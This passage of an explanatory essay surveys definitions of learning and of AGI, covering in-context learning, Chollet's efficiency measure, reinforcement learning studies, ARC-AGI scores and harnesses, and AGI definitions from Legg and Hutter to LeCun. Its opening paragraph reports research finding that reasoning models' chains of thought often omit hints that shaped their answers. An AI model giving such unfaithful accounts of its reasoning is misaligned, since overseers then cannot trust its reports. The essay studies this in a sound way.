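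Another Anthropic team tested in 2025 whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain should mention that. The team reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the models did not always do so, and He and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that chains often fail to state the true reasons for answers. The usual training rewards the final answer, so it does little to make chains more faithful. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains.

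People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, none of them mentioned its position. This resembles a hint test, because the experimenters knew about an influence that the shoppers left out. If an unfaithful explanation showed that a model doesn't reason, it would show the same about people.

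But a chain of thought written before the answer is more like the marks a pupil makes on paper than like a shopper's explanation. The carried 1 above a column of figures has to be part of the calculation, but it doesn't have to describe what happened in the pupil's brain. Suppose she is adding 36 and 59, and someone changes the 1 to a 2 while she looks away. If she then gets 105 instead of 95, she was using the mark, however she explains her method afterwards.

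## Definitions of learning

A language model's written steps last only as long as the conversation, unlike the pupil's carried 1, which stays on the paper after she finishes the sum. Anything else the model picks up in the conversation is also lost when it ends. Whether the model has learned such things depends on the definition of learning, as the example of a made-up notation shows.

A user invents the sign § and gives a model three examples: 3§4 = 11, 5§2 = 9 and 6§6 = 35. The model infers that x§y means x × y − 1. It answers 83 for 7§12 and gets the next fifty problems right. The next morning, the user types 7§12 in a new conversation, and the model can't interpret the sign because its weights never changed and the examples are no longer in its input.

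### Improvement with experience

The standard definition, from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), is that a program learns from experience if the experience improves its performance on a class of tasks, by some measure. In the § case, the experience is the three examples, the tasks are expressions with §, and the measure is the share of right answers. That share rises from about zero to 100%, so the model has learned.

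But the definition doesn't specify when to measure performance, which matters because the improvement is gone by the next morning. It also doesn't specify what counts as the program. If the program is only the weights, it never improved. If it also includes the input, it improved until the input was removed.

Mitchell's definition is also broad. Under it, a table that stores every sum it receives learns addition, since it gets more sums right as it grows. A system that needs three examples and one that needs three million also both count as learning. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill, and language models are less sample-efficient than people. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on little text, estimated in 2023 that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained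 its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison is uneven, because the child also sees and touches things, and because the model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its text. Even so, the gap is large enough that some researchers want the definition of learning to include efficiency.

### Efficient acquisition of new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can buy any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

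w · s · G / (P + E),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in some range. Here w is the value people place on the task and s is the skill the system reaches.

The other three quantities are fractions of the information in a solution, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share the system has before it starts. E, for experience, is the share it receives as relevant and new information during training. G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly are given.

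Suppose one system starts with 200 of the 1,000 bits, gets 400 from training and still lacks 400. Its fraction is 400 / (200 + 400), or about 0.67. Another starts with 800, gets 100 from training and still lacks 100, so its fraction is 100 / (800 + 100), or about 0.11. Even if the two end up equally skilled, the first scores six times as high.

The formula includes G because a rule that fits every past example may still fail on new ones. In Chollet's example, a learner sees that the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When the shortest rule for the training examples also works well enough on new ones, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the measure of intelligence, as would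 be the case for memorizing a phone book, even in one reading.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program for a task. It is also unclear what counts as the learner in a language model. It could be the training procedure, whose experience is trillions of tokens, or the finished model, whose experience of § is three short examples but which already knew how to multiply. An adult also already knows how to multiply, so the adult and the finished model would score about equally on this task.

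Chollet's formula doesn't penalise a system for forgetting what it learned, because for simplicity he has the system begin every new task from a blank state. He says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning.

He offers the definition as useful, not as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that acquiring them efficiently is a sign of intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, give a practical reason to prefer definitions based on learning. Researchers can measure how fast a system adapts to a new task, whereas a definition based on what it can already do requires an endless list of tests.

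### Learning from the prompt

The model's improvement with § is an example of what researchers call in-context learning, where material in the input improves a model's performance without changing its weights. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns something new from such examples or only draws on what it learned in training.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues gave models worked examples with random labels, such as film reviews marked positive or negative by chance, and accuracy barely fell. The examples seem to have served as reminders, indicating a kind of task that the models could already do. In the same year, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to continue lists of inputs and outputs. They tested the networks on new linear functions with random coefficients,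 so the networks could not have recalled the functions from training, yet they predicted further values about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method.

The § case is closer to the second result, because only the examples show what the sign means. But multiplying and subtracting 1 is so familiar that the model may only have had to select it from rules it had already learned. A notation with stranger rules would better test how much a model can learn from a prompt.

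### Sutton's argument from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning and wrote a well-known essay called "The Bitter Lesson", thinks that language models learn from the wrong source. His September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel contains roughly this argument:

1. To learn about the world, a system has to predict what will happen, especially after its own actions, and correct itself when something else happens.
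2. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person would write next.
3. After release, the consequences of what the model does leave its weights unchanged.
4. So a language model learns what people say about the world and not how the world works.

The first premise is too strong if it covers all learning about the world, since people learn from books that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and never act on that knowledge. It is more plausible as a claim about how a learner can check its beliefs. A reader who picks up a mistake from a book will keep believing it until something goes wrong.

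The second premise is true of the loss formula, but it separates text from the world too sharply. Much text describes events and what happened after them, so to predict the end of "I dropped the glass bottle on the concrete and it", a model has to predict what glass does. Sutton can answer that the model is still only learning what other people reported. It can't drop a bottle to check whether the report is typical.

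Patel objected that imitation at least gives a model a starting point. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so a model that never produces one has nothing to learn from, and a network with random weights would almost never solve the baker's problem. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at some truth, and that there is no right thing to say when predicting text. His reply fits casual conversation better than arithmetic, where there are right answers.

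Sutton's own work with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, also supports Patel here. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton praise AlphaProof, an earlier mathematics system from the same company. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then learned from the consequences of its own attempts, generating 100 million more proofs by interacting with a program that checks them.

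Reinforcement learning now gives language models consequences too, for example by rewarding them when their code passes its tests, so the second premise no longer describes all of training. Silver and Sutton want to go much further, with agents that learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience and get rewards based on measurable effects. For instance, a health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate rather than on whether a rater liked its advice.

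The § case illustrates the remaining premise, the third. If the user tells the model that 82 was wrong, the model will adjust for the rest of the conversation but lose the correction afterwards. Sutton's argument is therefore a stronger objection to models that stop learning at release than to pretraining.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model do more often what it could already do. If so, it adds less than it seems to. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 −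 p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 of them and no chance of solving the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

After training, the model does much better than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem. But the base model solves more of the problems when each gets 46 or more attempts, so the training has narrowed the range of what the model can do.

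Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more likely to find solutions that the base model could already find, but doesn't enable them to find new ones. This is plausibly because the reward can only strengthen something that the model produces at least occasionally. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did expand the range of problems that models could solve.

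One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some of the chains of thought by hand and found valid ones, even for hard problems. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its chain of thought correct. By this stricter measure, the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the base model on some mathematics tests, however many attempts both had.

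The training may also have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on the tasks where the original model had been weakest.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model functions that change strings of letters, one function at a time. They invented the functions so that the model couldn't know them from pretraining. They then trained it on pairs of functions, with one applied to the output of the other. Reinforcement learning on these pairs enabled the model to handle longer combinations it had never practised, but supervised training on the same pairs did not. This looks like a new ability made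 from old ones, much as most new proofs consist of known steps.

Part of the dispute is over what it means to say that a model "already has the ability". A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model can write any proof. If having the ability means only that the probability is above zero, reinforcement learning can never create a new ability. But it seems odd to say that a model had an ability if it would have needed 10³⁰ attempts to show it. The useful factual question is how improbable the right solutions were before reinforcement learning, and the answer differs between tasks. All four studies also used open models that are small by the standards of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the much longer training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, or its rivals.

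### ARC-AGI as a test of learning efficiency

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning as he defines it. The tasks avoid language and acquired knowledge, and rely only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. They give the solver very little experience of each new rule.

The first version, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People need about 30 seconds per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The best 2024 entry that the foundation mentions scored 53.5%, using models that kept training on each task's examples during the test. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 that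 had trained on the public tasks scored 75.7%. Base models that answer immediately still did poorly in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its tasks combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% with a model of four billion weights. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

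The foundation doubts that these scores show only efficient learning. Developers can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's own colour codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In Chollet's terms, such practice raises P and lowers G, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also describes a specialised network with just 7 million weights that scored 45% on the first version, which suggests that a fairly good score doesn't require general intelligence.

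ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games. The player sees a picture of 64 × 64 cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Without instructions, the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and apply what they learn on one level to the next. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and deliberately different.

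The score depends on how many actions the system needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, it gets (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. So a system that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores 6/15 × 1/4, or 10%, for the game.

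The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game as long as at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was at first the second-best of the ten players. By April it was roughly the median of those who finished the level, which is easier to beat.

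These scores are for the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. The scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
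| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

The last two scores belong to the same model in the same month, and they differ because of what it could remember. In July OpenAI had noticed that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol's past moves and brief notes, but dropped the oldest part of that record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

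One reason the foundation used a bare harness is that a custom harness can raise a model's score through its designers' knowledge of a game. With a harness that researchers had written for a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The higher score reflects what the researchers knew about the first game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer. OpenAI's two settings are general settings of this kind.

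ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore reports both results. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

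The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning per move. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

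Using the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and the order of planned moves in its own shorthand. ARC Prize had expected AI systems might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. It now says that Astra has passed human parity in action efficiency and calls this a step change. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize adds that the model also learns new environments more efficiently.

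ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra still earns less than two-thirds of the points.

Chollet's formula suggests a further limit of counting actions, which measures experience within a game but not what the model had learned beforehand. A player who has practised on thousands of similar games will need few actions even without learning efficiently. Keeping the test games private and unusual reduces this advantage without removing it. There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, had this advantage. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games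 by Guanghan Ning, its gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The Decoder notes that this fits training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it. The same comparison for Astra would help show how much of its result comes from efficient learning and how much from practice.

Systems and people can also be compared by the money spent per game, as well as by the actions they take. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

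### Learning that lasts

Astra learns each game the way the other model learned §, from material in its context and with no change to its weights. Continual learning is more demanding because the system has to keep what it learns after release without losing what it knew before.

The second condition is hard for neural networks because the same weights store many things at once. Training on new material can overwrite old skills, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Developers also run one set of weights for millions of users, so anything one user taught the model, including mistakes, would reach all the others.

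Most products avoid the problem by keeping notes. The harness saves a line such as "x§y means x × y − 1" and puts it back into the input the next morning. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a more elaborate version for ARC-AGI-3, built around Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent keeps written memories and revises them at intervals and after every lost game or completed level. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), so that a wrong idea is less likely to affect later decisions.

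With such notes, the model and harness together have learned by Mitchell's definition, even by the next morning. The weights have not changed, which is why *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) could give GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Notes are enough for a rule that fits on one line, but they work less well for skills that nobody can write down, such as judging which of two proofs is more promising. A long record also takes up space needed for the task itself.

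A model can learn new material by changing its weights, but this can damage what it learned earlier. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a new passage and then train on those notes. It correctly answered 47% of questions about passages that were no longer in its prompt, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

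Some companies do update a released model from its users' behaviour. In September 2025 the programming company Cursor described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model gets a reward when a user accepts a suggestion and a penalty for a rejection, and Cursor releases new versions several times a day. The model therefore learns from consequences after release, much as Sutton wants, but it learns only one narrow task, and each update applies to all users. If a programmer explains a private notation to the model, it can still use that notation later only if the notation is in the files it reads.

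## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Some definitions of AGI require lasting learning and others don't mention it, so a model that can't permanently learn one programmer's notation might still count as AGI under some of them. The definitions also use very different measures, including rewards in simulated worlds, paid work, and scores on psychological tests.

### Reward in all computable environments

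The broadest definition applies to any agent, including a dog or a chess program. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, the paper describes everything an agent does as a repeating cycle in which the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. An agent that keeps track of past results will also do well if the coins are biased.

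The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a fixed reference computer. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

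The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well under these weights. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very badly because it earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere.

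The formula gives a degree of intelligence but no threshold for AGI. The threshold could be a person's score, but nobody knows what that score is.

Nobody can compute the score exactly either, because K, like Chollet's formula, relies on shortest programs. To find the shortest program for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and see whether it produces the same description. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter therefore propose testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments, replacing K with a computable measure that also counts how long a program runs. Legg and Veness developed this idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but they say building a practical test is not straightforward.

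Hutter himself co-wrote the most damaging objection, which concerns the choice of reference computer. A program for one computer will run on another if a translator comes with it, so changing the reference computer changes K by at most the length of the translator. That difference is small relative to a large K, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

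Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference computer on which it scores almost as high as possible, even if the agent does nothing. For an agent that does nothing, that reference computer puts nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives no further reward. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

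A defender can reply that such a computer is contrived, because it has very short programs for very strange worlds. This seems right, and an agent that does nothing would presumably score badly with any everyday programming language as the reference. But nobody has found a criterion for deciding which computers are natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 and failed because the probability distribution he needed doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some ordinary computer doesn't solve the problem, because "ordinary" would still have to be defined. The measure can probably separate very good agents from very bad ones, but when two agents are close, the choice of computer may decide which scores higher.

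The weights also favour environments that nobody cares about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those that need 100 bits or fewer. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of plain text, so a kitchen or a law firm would have almost no effect on the score. Legg and Hutter can answer that an agent which learns every simple pattern will also do reasonably well in many complicated worlds. This answer again relies on Occam's razor, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a justification for the formula.

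Legg and Hutter define intelligence by a machine's results, regardless of how it works. They accept that Block's lookup machine would therefore be intelligent if its enormous table let it succeed in a huge range of environments.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into two requirements. The systems must be good at many kinds of work, and they must do that work without a person directing every action.

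To test the definition, researchers would list the work that people do for pay, weight it by its value, and compare a system's work with people's. The charter leaves several choices open. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. A system that outperforms people at 60% of the tasks in every job, but can't do the rest, would outperform them at most tasks but couldn't do any job alone. "Humans" could mean average workers or experts. The nearest thing to a test is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that the company released in September 2025. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that these tasks are not whole jobs that people hold for months.

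Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody can assess the definition, because a test would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. Automation adds to that set. When a machine does some kind of work cheaply, the price of that work falls and people move to other work, which the machine then has to master as well. One reply is to fix the list of tasks, for example to the jobs of 2018. That makes the definition testable, but whether a system counts as AGI then depends on the year chosen. Most people in most countries worked on the land in 1800, so a fleet of self-driving farm machines might come close to AGI by a list from that year.

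The vagueness mattered to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test for AGI changed. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

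The profit test is a very poor measure of intelligence. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, earned more than $100 billion in 2022 alone, and a generally intelligent system might earn much less if several companies had one and competed on price. But the test was a contract term about when investors had received their agreed return, and a sum of money is easier to check than general intelligence. The reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, though, so the parties could still have argued about whether OpenAI's systems had that ability.

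In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The new agreement also made such a declaration matter less, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agreement had changed again and that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies.

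Greg Brockman supported that reading in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. According to a report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this to mean AGI has become a marketing term. But the charter's definition has not changed, and people can still hold OpenAI to it.

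### Rank among skilled adults

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* rates a system by how well it performs and how many kinds of task it can do. A narrow system handles one task or a clearly limited set, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

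| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None by an AI system | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
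| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would compare the system with people who are fluent in English. To be rated at a level, a general system has to reach it on most tasks. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on 40 of 100 tasks, the 60th on 30 and the 20th on the other 30. It reaches the 50th percentile, the threshold for Competent, on 70 tasks, so it is Competent if "most" means more than half, but only Emerging if "most" means 80%. Morris and colleagues didn't fix a list of tasks, so any rating also depends on who chooses them.

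No human would be a Competent AGI on this scale. A good accountant is far worse at surgery than the median surgeon and far worse at Finnish than the median Finnish translator, and she is also far below the median practitioner in nearly every other skill she hasn't trained for. It seems odd to define general intelligence in a way that excludes its only known examples. But the levels describe a technology that millions of people use for different purposes, and its ability to replace a range of specialists may matter more to them than its resemblance to any one person.

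### The profile of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes Gary Marcus and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, define AGI as a system with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their standard is an individual adult, explicitly not the combined skills of all such adults, and it leaves out motor skills and touch.

To make their definition of AGI measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical analysis of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities and weighted each at 10% to reward breadth. They count a system that scores 100% as an AGI.

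| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
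| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new facts, stories and procedures | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero. That part of the test covers abilities such as remembering the gist of a film or continuing to apply a user's earlier correction. These scores predate all the models of 2026. For several of those models, a tester would also have to decide whether notes kept by the harness count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test whether a system has the underlying ability, rather than a strategy that compensates for its absence, which suggests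 that notes should count for little.

Tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Legg and Hutter made this objection in 2007 to an earlier proposal to use psychological tests. When a person continues number sequences well, testers assume that the person has more than a collection of special routines for IQ test questions. A computer might have only those routines and be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can keep writing new ones. New questions make special routines less of a problem, but developers can still train a model on the specified kinds of task.

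The standard also fits some people poorly. A deaf adult could lose the whole 10% for auditory processing, yet nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. So general intelligence can't require the full profile, although the profile may still be good evidence of it. The separate scores are perhaps more useful than the total, since developers can use them to see which abilities a model lacks.

### Adaptation with limited resources

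All these definitions allow a system to use any amount of computation. The computer scientist Pei Wang instead defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", in 1995 wording that Legg and Hutter quote. By this he means that the system has finite processing power, must meet deadlines, and must accept problems its designers didn't foresee. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is related but doesn't count computing power.

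Wang's definition excludes Block's machine, which never adapts. To apply the definition, a tester could give a system a fixed amount of computing power and a stream of unfamiliar tasks with time limits, then check whether it improves and how it divides that computing power among the tasks.

Legg and Hutter object to definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources. They argue that the mention is unnecessary if every real system has limited resources, and wrong if someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the machines it made possible were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

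Wang can reply that a machine with unlimited resources would not need intelligence, because it could try every possible plan without judging which ones were promising. This dispute is partly about words, since both sides could agree on everything such a machine would do. But the two definitions also lead researchers to build different systems. Anyone who follows Legg and Hutter can first describe an ideal agent with unlimited computation and then approximate it, whereas Wang thinks a system has to be designed for limited resources from the beginning.

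Insects also adapt with limited knowledge and resources, so a definition of AGI based on adaptation needs a higher standard. Michael Timothy Bennett proposed one in a 2025 overview of the field that defines intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to discover things nobody knows yet, with a limited number of experiments. A natural test would be to give a system an open question and a budget, then have other laboratories try to replicate its findings.

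This standard may be too high, since most people are not scientists, or too low, since a system could make discoveries in one field and fail in others. Bennett's supporters could answer the second objection by requiring the system to be able to learn to do science in many fields, as people can.

### Proposals to replace or drop the term

Yann LeCun and his co-authors think that the search for a better definition of AGI is a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do things at once or only to learn them, and by whether the things are everything, everything important, everything people can do, or the important part of what people can do. They then argue as follows:

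1. Human intelligence is not general. People are good at what their survival depended on and bad at much else.
2. A definition that covers all computable tasks is infeasible.
3. A definition that covers only what people can do, or only what has economic value, is not about generality.
4. So definitions of AGI are either infeasible or inconsistent with their own name.

Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to support the first premise. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time and memory,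 and that people can't see how much they are unable to do.

For the second premise, Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection by pointing out that the usual versions of the theorem give all environments equal weight, which their formula doesn't. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But tasks can share a method, so a child who learns to add column by column doesn't need a separate share of effort for each sum.

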